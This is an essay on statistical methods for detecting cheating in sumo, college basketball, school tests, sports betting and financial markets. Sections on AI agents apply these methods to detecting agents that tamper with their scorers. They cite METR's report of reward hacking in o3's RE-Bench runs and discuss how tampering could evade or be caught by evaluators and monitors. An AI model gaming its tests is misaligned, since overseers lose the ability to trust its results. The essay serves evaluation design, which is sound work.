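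The excess also disappeared when the opponent was in the running for a tournament prize and so had his own reason to win. It disappeared again in tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of match-fixing, although there were only three of these, a small sample. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the wrestlers named as corrupt met, the one who needed the win had an excess of 26 points. When either wrestler had been named as honest, there was no significant excess. Effort can't easily explain why the excess depended on which wrestlers had been named as corrupt or honest.

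Contrary to one prediction, pairs of wrestlers who had met more often in the previous year showed no larger excess, even though frequent meetings should make a bargain easier to enforce.

Sumo officials had dismissed the allegations as inventions by disgraced former wrestlers, and the study did little to change opinion in Japan. In February 2011, it emerged that police investigating illegal gambling had found text messages on wrestlers' phones arranging the results of bouts. The Japan Sumo Association cancelled its March tournament. The messages confirmed that match-fixing existed, but they date from about a decade after the study's data end, so they can't confirm its estimate of how common fixing was.

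### Strong favourites in college basketball

A similar study of American college basketball held up much less well. Gamblers bet on whether the favourite will win by more than a set margin, called the point spread. In "point shaving", players on the favoured team deliberately keep the margin below the spread. A team favoured by 14 points can do this and still win comfortably, so it makes sense to look for point shaving among strong favourites.

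Wolfers's *Point Shaving* (2006) analysed 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005. According to Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006), favourites as a whole beat the spread 50.01% of the time, but teams favoured by 12 points or more beat it only 48.37% of the time. These strong favourites also fell just short of the spread far more often than weaker ones did.

Wolfers assumed that honest winning margins would be symmetrical around the spread. A team favoured by 14 should then win by 1 to 13 points as often as by 15 to 27. Strong favourites won by less than the spread more often than this assumption predicts, so Wolfers inferred that about 6% of their games involved point shaving.

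Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, looked for the same pattern in games where fixing was unlikely. They first took games in which the spread had widened before the start, a sign that more money was being bet on the favourite than against it. The patterns were very similar in the 4,350 games where the spread widened and the 4,956 where it fell or stayed the same (counts from the University of Illinois' *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving*).

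Fixers might have kept their bets small enough not to move the spread. Bernhardt and Heston therefore looked at games between lesser teams, for which Las Vegas bookmakers set no spread because so few people bet on them, and estimated from ratings of team strength how much the favourite should win by. Favourites again won by slightly less than the estimate more often than by slightly more, though hardly anyone had a reason to bribe them.

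They favored ordinary strategy as the explanation. A team that is slightly ahead near the end holds on to the ball to use up time, which leaves both teams fewer chances to score. A team that is far ahead has no need to do this. Narrow leads therefore stay narrow while some large leads keep growing, which makes the distribution of winning margins lopsided.

Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments*, tested this idea with a model of teams that care only about winning. He estimated the model from the first halves of real games and used it to simulate the second halves. Wolfers's test implied a rate of point shaving in these simulated games that was statistically indistinguishable from Wolfers's original estimate, even though the simulations contained no cheating.

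Bookmakers may also distort the comparison. In *Totals Markets as Evidence Against Widespread Point Shaving*, Borghesi, Paul and Weinbach studied bets on the total points scored in a game. Gamblers prefer to bet on high totals, so bookmakers set the line too high, and scores fall just short of it more often than they just exceed it. Gamblers also like to back favourites, which could push point spreads too high in the same way.

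Some researchers still think the pattern reflects cheating. Diemer and Leeds (2010), in *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball*, found that the pattern was not significant in post-season games, when players have less incentive to shave points. Comparing games with different incentives is the right kind of test, but post-season games may also differ in how hard teams play and how evenly matched they are. *Failing to Cover* reports that results cluster on both sides of the outcome expected without corruption, which could mean that favourites and underdogs both shave points. According to *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review of the debate, most later research rejected the claim that point shaving was widespread.

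Point shaving happens, and the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2025) revisited Heston's work because the FBI was reportedly investigating point shaving. But individual scandals don't make Wolfers's estimate reliable if honest games produce the same pattern. His comparison failed because strong favourites differ from other teams both in how safely they can cheat and in how their games unfold. The sumo study compared the same two wrestlers with and without the incentive, and found a reversal in their next meeting that honest effort would not produce.

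### Teachers who changed answer sheets

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) had an advantage over both earlier studies because they could test their suspicions. They started with the question-by-question answers of Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, and combined two kinds of evidence to look for signs that teachers or administrators had tampered with the tests.

One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain between 0 and 1 and calculated

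g₁² + (1 − g₂)²,

where g₁ is the rank of this year's gain and g₂ is the rank of the same pupils' gain the next year. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as identical answers to a run of questions or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Strange answer patterns and a sharp rise and fall in test scores can each occur without cheating, but in ordinary classes the two were largely unrelated. Jacob and Levitt used those classes to predict how many of the classes with the strangest answers should also have had a sharp rise and fall. The actual number was much higher, and from the excess they estimated that serious cheating took place in 4% to 5% of classes each year.

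Apparent cheating also rose where the incentives to cheat were stronger. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national reading norms, and it stopped automatically moving low-scoring pupils up a grade. In low-achieving classes, the probation policy raised the share of tests with apparent cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall average of 1.1%. High-achieving classes, which were unlikely to be affected by either policy, showed no significant change.

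*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes an experiment in Chicago's public schools. In spring 2002 the head of the school system, Arne Duncan, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes to test again. Three to four weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and closely guarded the answer sheets. The sample included classes suspected of cheating, classes with large gains but normal answers (which probably had good teachers), and 24 classes chosen at random.

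The table gives the average gain from the previous year to the first test, then the change between that test and the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Classes | Number | Reading gain | Reading retest | Maths gain | Maths retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gain | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Odd answers, no large gain | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
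| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Normal answers, large gain | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random, both subjects combined | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than half of their reading gain within weeks. This drop would be weak evidence of cheating without other groups for comparison. Staff told pupils that the retest would not affect them, so the pupils may have tried less hard, and unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nobody cheats. Maths gives the fairest comparison, because the most suspicious classes and the classes that probably had good teachers started with nearly equal gains. The suspicious classes then lost 10.7 points, while the classes with probable good teachers lost 3.3.

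The retest is the strongest of the three designs because it removed the opportunity to cheat while the pupils and the subject stayed the same. The sumo and basketball researchers had to find situations where incentives already differed, then argue that no other difference mattered. Jacob and Levitt also chose the suspicious classes before they saw any retest scores, so they could not fit their prediction to the outcome. If the odd answers had come from unusual teaching, those classes should have kept their gains, as the good teachers' classes did.

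Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor that a class's scores would fall on the retest. Identical blocks of answers were a weak predictor, even though they look much more incriminating.

### Why a pattern does not identify the cheat

Even when fixing explains all the excess wins, many of the wins are honest. Sumo wrestlers who needed a win on the last day of a tournament would win about 75 of 100 such bouts. By Duggan and Levitt's estimate, 50 of those wins were fixed and 25 honest. An investigator who accused every winner would be wrong a third of the time, despite overwhelming evidence that fixing existed.

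The same approach would work much worse in basketball. Strong favourites failed to beat the spread in nearly 52% of their games. If Wolfers was right that 6% of their games were fixed, at most about one in nine of those failures would involve point shaving. In an interview for KSUT's *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006), Wolfers said that his method could show that a problem existed but not where to look.

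The Chicago retest came closer to identifying a culprit because it tested individual classes. But a fall in scores does not show whether the teacher, the principal or the school's test coordinator was responsible, or whether that person altered the answer sheets, gave pupils the answers or taught them the questions beforehand. A teacher who had unknowingly used real exam questions for practice could also cause a fall. Chicago officials investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls by examining erasures and visiting the schools.

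Tampering can occur without leaving a detectable pattern. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to simulate crude cheating, their method caught only 4% of cases in which they changed three answers for a quarter of the class. It caught more than half of the cases in which they changed six answers for half the class, and flagged good teachers who produced equally large gains only 2% of the time.

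### What the comparison needs for AI agents

With agents, an evaluator can build the comparison instead of searching for one. This requires two versions of each task, identical except that the agent can alter the scorer in only one of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts at each version and passes 46% of the time when it can alter the scorer and 40% when it can't. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 10.3.

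The formula from the sumo study then puts the share of runs with tampering at (0.46 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 10%. This assumes that tampering always works and that the agent is equally likely to try it whether or not it could have passed honestly. About 100 of the 460 passes would involve tampering, but the scores would not show which ones.

The two versions have to give the agent the same information. If the evaluator hides the scorer completely, an honest agent can't run the tests and fix its own mistakes. Its score would then fall for reasons unrelated to tampering, just as basketball margins can become lopsided without bribes. In a better control, the agent sees the same test results, but the scorer runs on a separate machine that the agent can't change.

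METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench but in less than 1% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference might arise because agents could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench tasks. But the two sets also contain different kinds of work, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from seeing the scoring function.

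The payoff from tampering is harder to vary on its own. An evaluator could tell the agent in one version that a pass mark of 80% matters, and in the other that it doesn't, then look for a cluster of scores just above 80%. But an honest agent might produce the same cluster by working harder until it passes and then stopping.

A retest can be easier with agents than with pupils. If the agent's task is to write a program, the evaluator can save the program and grade it again with new tests on a scorer the agent never touched. The program is unchanged, so a lower score can't come from less effort the second time. It could still come from honest work that fits the original tests too closely, so the evaluator also needs to regrade programs written without access to the scorer. If scores drop much more for programs written with access, their original scores were probably inflated, though the cause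 could be an answer left in a readable file rather than tampering.

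## Betting prices as evidence of a fix

Sumo bouts, basketball margins and exam scores show only what happened, so an investigator has to infer intent from them. Betting on sport also leaves a record from before the result. Someone who has paid a football team to concede two late goals makes money only by betting on those goals beforehand, and large bets move the odds. A suspicious bet may therefore be evidence that somebody knew what was coming.

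### Comparing the odds with a forecast

Decimal odds give the total payout on a winning one-dollar bet, including the stake. At odds of 2.50, a bettor breaks even in the long run by winning 1/2.50, or 40%, of the time. That percentage is the implied probability. The implied probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to slightly more than 100% because the bookmaker builds in a profit margin, so analysts scale them down to total 100%.

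A monitoring system needs its own forecast to compare with those probabilities. *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* (Forrest and McHale, 2019) describes systems for football and tennis that update their forecasts during the match and compare them in real time with the odds on websites around the world. Before kick-off, a football model can estimate each team's strength from its past results. During the match, it also uses the score, the time left and any players sent off.

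A simple model treats goals as random events that occur at a steady average rate. If it expects m more goals, the chance of at least one is

1 − e⁻ᵐ.

Suppose the favourite leads 2–0 with 15 minutes left, and the two teams together score once every 30 minutes on average. Under the model, the expected number of further goals is 0.5, so the chance of another goal is 39% and the fair odds are 2.54. If bookmakers offer 1.50 on another goal and 2.50 on no more goals, those odds imply probabilities of 66.7% and 40%, or 62.5% and 37.5% after scaling them to add up to 100%. The market's estimate of the chance of another goal is then 23 percentage points above the model's.

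If the model is right, a bet on a goal at odds of 1.50 loses about 41 cents per dollar on average. Those odds would be accurate only if the teams were scoring about twice as often as the model predicts.

The gap is easier to interpret if the analyst follows it over time. The odds on another goal should lengthen with every minute that passes without one. In this example, they don't:

| Minutes left | Model's chance of another goal | Fair odds | Market odds |
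|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39% | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 28% | 3.53 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 15% | 6.51 | 1.50 |

With five minutes left, the gap has doubled to about 47 points. Bettors are still backing a goal as heavily as before, although there is much less time to score it.

The method assumes that honest odds stay close to a good forecast. McHale explained why to expect this in a 2018 book chapter, *The Use of Forensic Statistics to Identify Corruption in Sport*, according to *Anti-Match Fixing*, the University of Liverpool's account of how Forrest and McHale's research influenced sport. The usual argument comes from the economics of efficient markets. If the odds on an outcome are too generous, well-informed bettors can profit by backing it, and their bets push the odds back towards the true probability.

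Researchers can run the same comparison on old matches. *Using Forecasting to Detect Corruption in International Football* (Reade and Akie, 2013) uses odds from 63 bookmakers on more than 9,000 international matches to assess a claim by Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals had fixed almost 300 such matches. Bookmakers watch one another's odds and often copy them, so the 63 sets of odds are not 63 independent opinions.

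### Innocent reasons for a gap

Betting prices can differ from the model's forecast without a fix, because bettors may have better information. They may have heard that a goalkeeper is ill, or noticed that a team already sure of qualifying has rested its best players. A team that needs one more goal to go through will attack recklessly, which makes goals at both ends more likely. A model that uses only the score and the time accounts for none of this.

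Some markets are also so thin that a gap is weak evidence of a fix. Few people bet on lower-division matches, and a bookmaker may cut its odds after a handful of modest bets because it suspects that the bettors know something. If other bookmakers copy the new odds, one bookmaker's suspicion can look like a worldwide shift in betting. A model can also be badly wrong about an obscure team because the data on that team is less reliable.

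An alert from the model therefore starts an investigation. Analysts look for team news, check how much money was behind the price movement and watch how the teams played. In the process Forrest and McHale describe, the analysts finally assess how likely it is that the match was fixed.

Timing can rule out some innocent causes. If the odds moved just after a club announced an injury, the announcement probably explains the movement. If they moved an hour earlier, somebody may have had private information, but it could still have been about the injury. Knowing a medical result in advance can be as profitable as knowing about a bribe, and the odds may look the same in both cases.

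The method also misses many fixes. It can't detect a fix that two clubs arrange for sporting reasons if nobody bets on it, as with the sumo wrestlers who traded wins to protect their rank. A fixer who does bet can place small bets with many bookmakers, or choose matches so popular that the extra money barely affects the odds.

### The Skënderbeu rulings

The best-known legal test of this evidence involved KS Skënderbeu, then the leading football club in Albania. UEFA, the governing body of European football, has had a Betting Fraud Detection System since 2009. Football Legal's *KS Skënderbeu Case* (2020) reports that the system covers every match in UEFA's competitions and in the top two divisions and the cup of each member country. Sportradar, a sports-data company, does the monitoring.

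The system had produced reports on more than 50 of Skënderbeu's matches by 2016, when UEFA excluded the club from the next season's Champions League. UEFA's rules let it exclude any club that had taken part, directly or indirectly, in fixing a match, so it did not have to prove which player or official was responsible. The club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the highest appeal body for most sports, and argued that betting reports could not establish its guilt.

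The arbitrators applied a standard of proof called "comfortable satisfaction". It requires more than showing that an allegation is probably true, but less than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Arbitrators also consider how serious the allegation is. The standard has no fixed percentage, so a ruling that the evidence met it doesn't show how probable the arbitrators thought the fix was.

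In its award, CAS 2016/A/4650, the panel distinguished between two parts of the betting reports. The quantitative part compared expected and actual odds mathematically. The qualitative part was the analysts' judgement of what could explain the difference, including the teams' motives and what happened on the pitch. The panel held that the quantitative part would not be reliable on its own. It was willing to rely on the reports because people had examined the numbers and at least three analysts had to agree before the system reported a match as suspicious.

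The three analysts' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose each analyst would wrongly blame a fix for 5% of innocent gaps. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would wrongly blame a fix for only 1 innocent gap in 8,000. But suppose 1% of innocent gaps have a cause that nobody outside the dressing room knows about, and this misleads all three analysts. They would unanimously accuse an innocent team in at least 1 case in 100, about 80 times as often. Analysts who work for the same company and look at the same data are likely to share some of their mistakes.

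The panel also relied on Forrest and McHale's 2015 review of the monitoring system. According to the University of Liverpool, the award "adheres to the unrebutted findings of Profs. Forrest and McHale". Because the findings were unrebutted, the arbitrators did not have to choose between competing experts. Sportradar and UEFA had both asked for the review, and McHale's chapter lists it as a commissioned report. The findings may still be right, but a panel's acceptance of unchallenged evidence is a weak test of how often a system makes mistakes.

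UEFA's one-season exclusion of the club was a preliminary measure. In 2018 UEFA's disciplinary body banned Skënderbeu from European competition for ten years and fined it €1 million. The club appealed again to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS 2018/A/5734). After a hearing in April 2019, the court found to its comfortable satisfaction that the club was responsible for match-fixing, and held that the punishment was proportionate.

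Skënderbeu did win one case, against the Albanian football association's own sanctions. The Court of Arbitration for Sport set them aside because the association's rules provided no proper legal basis for them. The panel stressed that it had not found the evidence unreliable, and called UEFA's betting reports a valuable tool for detecting and punishing match-fixing.

The club then took the ten-year ban to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, which can review CAS awards on narrow grounds. Football Legal reports that the tribunal rejected the application in March 2020 because the club could not show that CAS had violated its procedural rights. The tribunal's decision therefore adds little support for the betting evidence. The other rulings concerned the same club and largely the same reports, so they do not amount to repeated tests of the method.

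The CAS panel would not have accepted the odds without the analysts' judgements about the football, but accounts of the case sometimes overstate what it decided. The University of Liverpool writes that CAS ruled evidence from betting markets "sufficient" to prosecute match-fixers, which is accurate only if that evidence includes the analysts' judgements. García, who comments on the award in *UEFA’s betting fraud detection system*, had a stake in it as UEFA's main counsel in the case and its head of disciplinary matters.

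### The referee Joseph Lamptey

The Skënderbeu panel had to judge whether a team's poor play was deliberate. A referee's decisions can be easier to assess, because the rules state what the decision should have been.

In November 2016, Joseph Odartei Lamptey of Ghana refereed a World Cup qualifying match between South Africa and Senegal. He gave South Africa a penalty for handball, although replays showed the ball hitting a Senegalese defender's leg. South Africa scored from it and won 2–1. FIFA (2018), football's world governing body, reported that the Court of Arbitration for Sport had upheld its decision to ban him for life for unlawfully influencing the result.

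The arbitrators concluded that Lamptey had deliberately made two wrong decisions so that enough goals would be scored for certain bets to win. They saw a clear link between those decisions and unusual movements in the odds. McHale assessed the betting evidence and testified in the case, according to the University of Liverpool. FIFA ordered the teams to replay the match.

Neither the referee's errors nor the movement in the odds would have been enough evidence alone, because honest referees make terrible mistakes and odds often move for no obvious reason. But an honest referee's future mistakes can't influence bets already placed. Suppose errors this damaging happen in 1 honest match in 1,000, and the odds move this suspiciously towards more goals in 1 in 500. If the two are unrelated, they should occur together in only 1 honest match in 500,000.

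The same multiplication would be wrong for a team that played badly after the odds moved against it, because an injury to its best player could cause both the betting and the bad play even in an honest match. The case against the referee is stronger because it is hard to think of an innocent event that would both lead people to bet on more goals and make a referee see a handball that did not happen.

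### How many matches the monitors flag

In its report for 2024, Sportradar counted 1,108 suspicious matches among the more than 850,000 it monitored across 70 sports, or about 1 in 770. The International Betting Integrity Association, a group of bookmakers that share alerts about suspicious betting by their own customers, reported 219 alerts for the same year. The two totals come from different methods and sets of matches, so the difference between them is little evidence of which system is more accurate. Both totals may include mistakes, and both leave out fixes that nobody noticed, so neither measures how much match-fixing there is.

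Sportradar has claimed that its system has flagged thousands of matches without a false positive. That would require extraordinary accuracy because nearly all matches are honest, which creates the same base-rate problem that transcript monitors face. A system that wrongly flagged 1 honest match in 10,000 would produce about 85 false flags in 850,000 matches, equal to roughly 8% of Sportradar's flags for 2024. At 1 in 1,000, it would produce about 850, equal to more than three-quarters of those flags.

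To count its false positives, Sportradar would need to know which of the flagged matches were honest. It can learn that a match was fixed if somebody confesses or the police find messages or payments. Learning that a match was honest is much harder, because an investigation that finds nothing may only mean that the fixers hid the evidence. If the company counts a flag as false only when somebody proves that the match was honest, it could easily have made many mistakes without recording any.

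Some flags have led to outside confirmation. Vice's *How to catch a match fixer* describes how Sportradar's analysts noticed strange betting on a match involving AFC Hornchurch, a part-time club on the edge of London. The match eventually exposed a multimillion-dollar fixing ring that extended to Australia, Singapore and Hungary, and several players with a Melbourne club later pleaded guilty. Their pleas are much better evidence that the method works than a sporting sanction based on the betting report, because such a sanction can't independently confirm the report.

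Successful cases still don't give an error rate, because investigators are likely to pursue the strongest flags. Suppose independent investigators instead picked 100 flagged matches at random and established the truth about every one. Even if all 100 were fixed, the true share of false flags could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. This follows from the "rule of three", by which the upper limit on the error rate after n cases without an error is roughly 3/n.

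A more practical test would use matches whose odds movements were explained later. An outside examiner could give analysts the odds and video from matches where a documented injury moved the odds, without mentioning the injury. The examiner would mix these with matches that fixers had admitted to fixing and count how many of each kind the analysts flagged. The test would measure how analysts perform when they lack the information that explains a gap, though it would not cover every innocent cause.

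A false accusation of match-fixing can be expensive for a club, even before any formal punishment. In a study of Italian football by Buraimo, Migali and Simmons, cited by the University of Liverpool, attendances at clubs named in match-fixing scandals fell by 16% more than at clubs with no scandal. The study did not look at false accusations, but supporters cannot tell which accusations are false when they first hear them.

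### The tennis players whose odds moved

In January 2016, BuzzFeed News and the BBC published an investigation into match-fixing in tennis, based partly on leaked documents. BuzzFeed also applied a version of the method to the betting odds for about 26,000 professional matches. It looked for matches in which a player's implied chance of winning changed by more than 10 percentage points between the opening and closing odds, then for players who had lost suspiciously many of those matches.

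BuzzFeed used the opening odds to simulate how often each player should have won. Fifteen players had lost far more often than the simulations predicted, and the results for four remained significant after a correction for the number of players tested. BuzzFeed did not name the players, and it warned that the analysis did not prove anyone had fixed a match. But it published its code and anonymised data, and a group of students soon identified the players.

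Critics pointed out that the odds on a tennis match can move a long way for innocent reasons. A player may be tired, injured or badly suited to the surface, or the first bookmakers to offer odds may have made a mistake. This is a problem for the simulation because, if the odds moved after bettors learned something true, the opening odds were wrong and an honest player should do worse than those odds imply.

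The error from using opening odds can be large. Suppose a player has 20 matches in which the odds move against them, from an opening 60% chance of winning to 45%, and wins only five. If the true chance is 60%, the probability of winning five or fewer is 0.16%. If it is 45%, the probability is 5.5%, about 35 times higher. An investigator who used the opening odds would expect 0.16 such results among 100 honest players with the same odds movements, when the true expectation is 5.5. Correcting for testing 100 players would not solve this, because the null model is wrong.

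The closing odds have the opposite problem. If fixers had moved them, they would already include the effect of the fix, and a corrupt player's defeats would look normal. The investigator needs a forecast that doesn't depend on the betting. *Statistical methods for detecting match-fixing in tennis*, a thesis from Lancaster University, therefore covers ways to improve models of tennis matches as well as ways to identify suspicious betting.

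Lucy (2016), in *Why don't statistics reveal when sports matches have been fixed?*, compared the difficulty of detecting fixed matches to that of identifying rogue doctors and nurses. The comparison fits BuzzFeed's analysis, which, like the calculation against Lucia de Berk, treated an estimated rate as the true rate for an honest person and took departures from it as signs of guilt.

An earlier match shows that even an extreme movement in the odds may reveal little about whether a match was fixed. In August 2007 Nikolay Davydenko, then ranked fourth in the world, played the much lower-ranked Martín Vassallo Argüello in Sopot, Poland. Davydenko won the first set, but the odds kept moving in his opponent's favour. He later retired with a foot injury. People had bet several million dollars on the match through Betfair, an online exchange. Betfair cancelled all the bets, which it had never done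 before. The men's tennis tour investigated for about a year and cleared both players.

The bettors might have known about a fix or about the injury. The odds alone could not distinguish between those explanations or show whether either player was involved in the bets.

### Who placed the bets

Bookmakers have details that the public odds don't show, such as which account placed each bet, when, and how the bet compares with the customer's usual behaviour. An account that normally stakes $20 on football but puts $10,000 on one basketball player's statistics is more suspicious than a professional gambler making the same bet. Investigators can also check whether several accounts share an address, a payment method or a connection to the player.

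In October 2025, US federal prosecutors charged the basketball player Terry Rozier over a game he played for the Charlotte Hornets in March 2023. They alleged that he told a friend he would leave the game early with a supposed injury, and that the friend passed this on to gamblers. According to the prosecutors, the gamblers then bet more than $200,000 that Rozier's statistics would be low. He left the game after less than ten minutes. Rozier pleaded not guilty.

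Betting companies had noticed the unusual bets on the day of the game. Rozier's league, the NBA, investigated at the time and did not find that he had broken its rules. Unlike federal investigators, the NBA could not force people outside the league to hand over their phones or bank records. The bets gave both the league and federal investigators a reason to look at Rozier, but the criminal case depends on evidence connecting him to the people who placed them.

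In an earlier case, in March 2024, a gambler bet $80,000 to win about $1.1 million that Jontay Porter of the Toronto Raptors would finish a game with low statistics. Porter played for less than three minutes, then left, saying he felt ill. The betting company froze the bet because it looked suspicious. The NBA banned Porter for life, and he pleaded guilty, admitting in court that he had left games early so that gamblers could win.

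Account records are especially useful for small bets of this type. A bet on one player's rebounds may be far too small to affect the odds on the game, so a system that watches only those odds would miss it. But even a perfect record of who bet what doesn't show what each person knew. The 2025 charges also covered bets based on private news that players would miss games. Betting on that news may be fraud, but a player who misses a game because of a real injury hasn't fixed anything.

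### What the equivalent would be for an agent

An AI agent doesn't usually bet on its own results, so an evaluator has to look for other signs that it expected an unusual success. For example, after the agent submits its work but before anyone grades it, the evaluator could ask it for the probability that it will pass. An answer of 95% would be odd on a task where the agent normally succeeds 10% of the time and usually predicts this accurately.

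Suppose agents report at least 95% confidence in 2% of honest runs and in 40% of runs where they have tampered with the scorer. Such a report then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of tampering. If 1% of runs involve tampering, the report raises the probability of tampering to about 17%. But an agent that found the solution in a readable file would have as much reason for confidence. Like a gambler who knows about an injury, it would have private information without having fixed the result.

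A match-fixer can make money from gambling only by betting or having a partner who bets, but an agent loses nothing by giving a modest prediction. A low prediction is therefore no evidence that the agent worked honestly. Some agents are also overconfident about poor work, so a high prediction may not indicate tampering. The evaluator would need many runs whose explanations are already known before trusting any likelihood ratio.

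Actions that make sense only if the agent expects to pass anyway may be more informative. Suppose an agent has eight hours to write a program and submits it after ten minutes without running it. This could be carelessness. But carelessness would be a less convincing explanation if the agent had edited the scorer before it stopped working on the program, because the edit gave it a reason to expect a pass whatever the program did.

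The closest equivalent to a tip-off before a match is the agent telling another agent, or writing in its own notes, that a check will pass even if the code is wrong. Because this records a specific expectation before the score exists, it is stronger evidence than a high score or an explanation the agent gives after someone questions it. As with the odds before the handball decision, the order of events matters, so the evaluator needs timestamps that the agent could not have changed.

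## How financial markets are watched for manipulation

Stock and futures exchanges keep records like a bookmaker's account data, but more detailed. The records show which account sent each order, when, at what price, and whether the trader later changed or cancelled it. Banks, brokers and exchanges search them for two main kinds of abuse. Insider dealing is trading on important information that the public doesn't have yet. Manipulation usually means giving other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price.

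### From an alert to a case

The search for manipulation starts with software. A simple rule might raise an alert when a customer buys a large number of shares in a company they have never traded before, just before a takeover announcement. An analyst then looks for an ordinary reason for the purchase and usually closes the alert. If the analyst can't find a reason, the firm has to decide whether to tell the regulator.

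Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit, a firm must file a suspicious transaction and order report as soon as it has a "reasonable suspicion" that an order or trade could be insider dealing, manipulation or an attempt at either. The firm doesn't have to think abuse is likely, let alone prove it. *Market Watch 69*, a newsletter from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that some firms applied a stricter test and considered filing a report only when they saw an obvious link between the customer and the source of the inside information. The regulator thinks the lack of a link isn't necessarily enough to close an alert.

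Australia's regulator, ASIC, has published how many alerts its surveillance produced and what became of them. The figures come from ASIC (2013) and ASIC (2014):

| Period | Alerts | Matters or inquiries taken further | Referred for investigation or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2013 | 20,938 | 94 | 25 |
| January to June 2014 | 17,091 | 122 | 21 |

That is roughly one referral for every 800 alerts, but the other 799 weren't necessarily false. One trader can cause many alerts. In 2011 Alan Jukes, a surveillance analyst at the Intercontinental Exchange in Europe, had a tool that raised hundreds a day about a single trader in crude oil futures, according to WatersTechnology's *Market Cops Dust for Fingerprints in Modern Spoofing Cases*. Analysts also close some alerts about real abuse because they can't find enough evidence. As with the flags on football matches, nobody establishes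 which of the closed cases were real abuse, so the share of false alerts is unknown. The ratio is a better guide to how much reading each referral takes.

In the UK, firms sent the FCA 3,806 reports in 2025, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing and 679 manipulation. Staff assess every report and either close it or open a preliminary review to gather more information. That process took an average of 80 days from receipt in 2024, according to the FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025).

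Few people are punished each year. In 2025/26 the FCA fined 12 people a total of £1.77 million for market abuse, and two others received a combined 11 years in prison for insider dealing and money laundering. Dividing those 14 people by 3,806 reports would not give a success rate, because cases take years, several reports can concern the same trades, and some reports go to regulators abroad.

A surveillance system can also fail without anyone noticing. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes a firm that believed its software was receiving all its customers' orders, when one feed had been missing for several years. The software kept producing alerts about other orders, which may have reassured the firm that everything was working. A team that monitors AI agents could have the same problem if transcripts from one group of runs never reached the monitor. One check is to send a made-up suspicious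 case through every feed and see whether it triggers an alert.

### Prices that move before the news

Alerts concern particular customers, but the FCA also estimates how often information leaks in the market as a whole, using a method called an event study. Takeover announcements usually push up the target company's share price, so the FCA measures how often the price had already risen unusually fast just before the announcement.

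Goldman, Hunt and colleagues (2014), in *Why has the FCA’s market cleanliness statistic for takeover announcements decreased*, set out the method the regulator used for a decade. The abnormal return on day t is the actual return minus the expected one:

ARₜ = rₜ − E(rₜ).

The expected return is the share's average daily return over the 240 trading days ending 11 days before the announcement. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for the last two days before the announcement. If it is higher than 90% of the same share's returns in the earlier period, the movement counts as abnormal. The market cleanliness statistic is the percentage of takeovers with an abnormal movement.

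Suppose a share normally gains 0.1% a day, then gains 3% and 4% in the two days before a takeover bid. Its cumulative abnormal return is 6.8%. If only a tenth of its earlier two-day returns were above 5%, the takeover counts as abnormal.

By definition, a tenth of ordinary two-day periods pass this test, so a clean market would score about 10%. With about 70 takeovers a year, its score would usually fall between 3% and 17%. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* gives scores of 10% for 2018 and 8% for 2021. Both scores are consistent with no leaks, although they can't rule out leaks that barely moved the price.

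Turbulent markets caused errors in both directions. If a crisis made all shares jump around in the two days before a bid, an ordinary movement could look like a leak. If the crisis fell in the earlier period, it raised the threshold and could hide a real one. Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues (2024), in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology*, replaced the old test with one that compares the target with the rest of the market. They use prices at five-minute intervals and measure the 48 hours before the announcement against a 60-day period. The steps are:

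1. Rank the target's 48-hour return against its own history, which gives a percentile.
2. Do the same for 500 randomly chosen UK shares over the same 48 hours.
3. Count the target's movement as abnormal if its percentile is in the top tenth of all these percentiles.

Whether a share counts now depends on how its percentile within its own history compares with those of other shares. A share at the 85th percentile counts if nearly all the others are lower, but one at the 95th does not if a fifth of the market is even higher.

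When Rahimi and colleagues tried this comparison on daily prices for 2020 to 2023, it flagged 21 takeovers that the old test had passed and cleared 11 that the old test had flagged. They call these the old test's false negatives and false positives. But nobody had established whether insiders had traded before those 32 takeovers, so the labels show only that the two tests disagreed.

The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* gives a score of 41.1% for 2025. If chance still produces an abnormal rise before 10% of clean takeovers, the formula from the sumo study gives (0.411 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), so about 35% of takeovers followed a rise that chance doesn't explain. This assumes that every leak produces an abnormal rise and that takeover targets otherwise behave like other shares.

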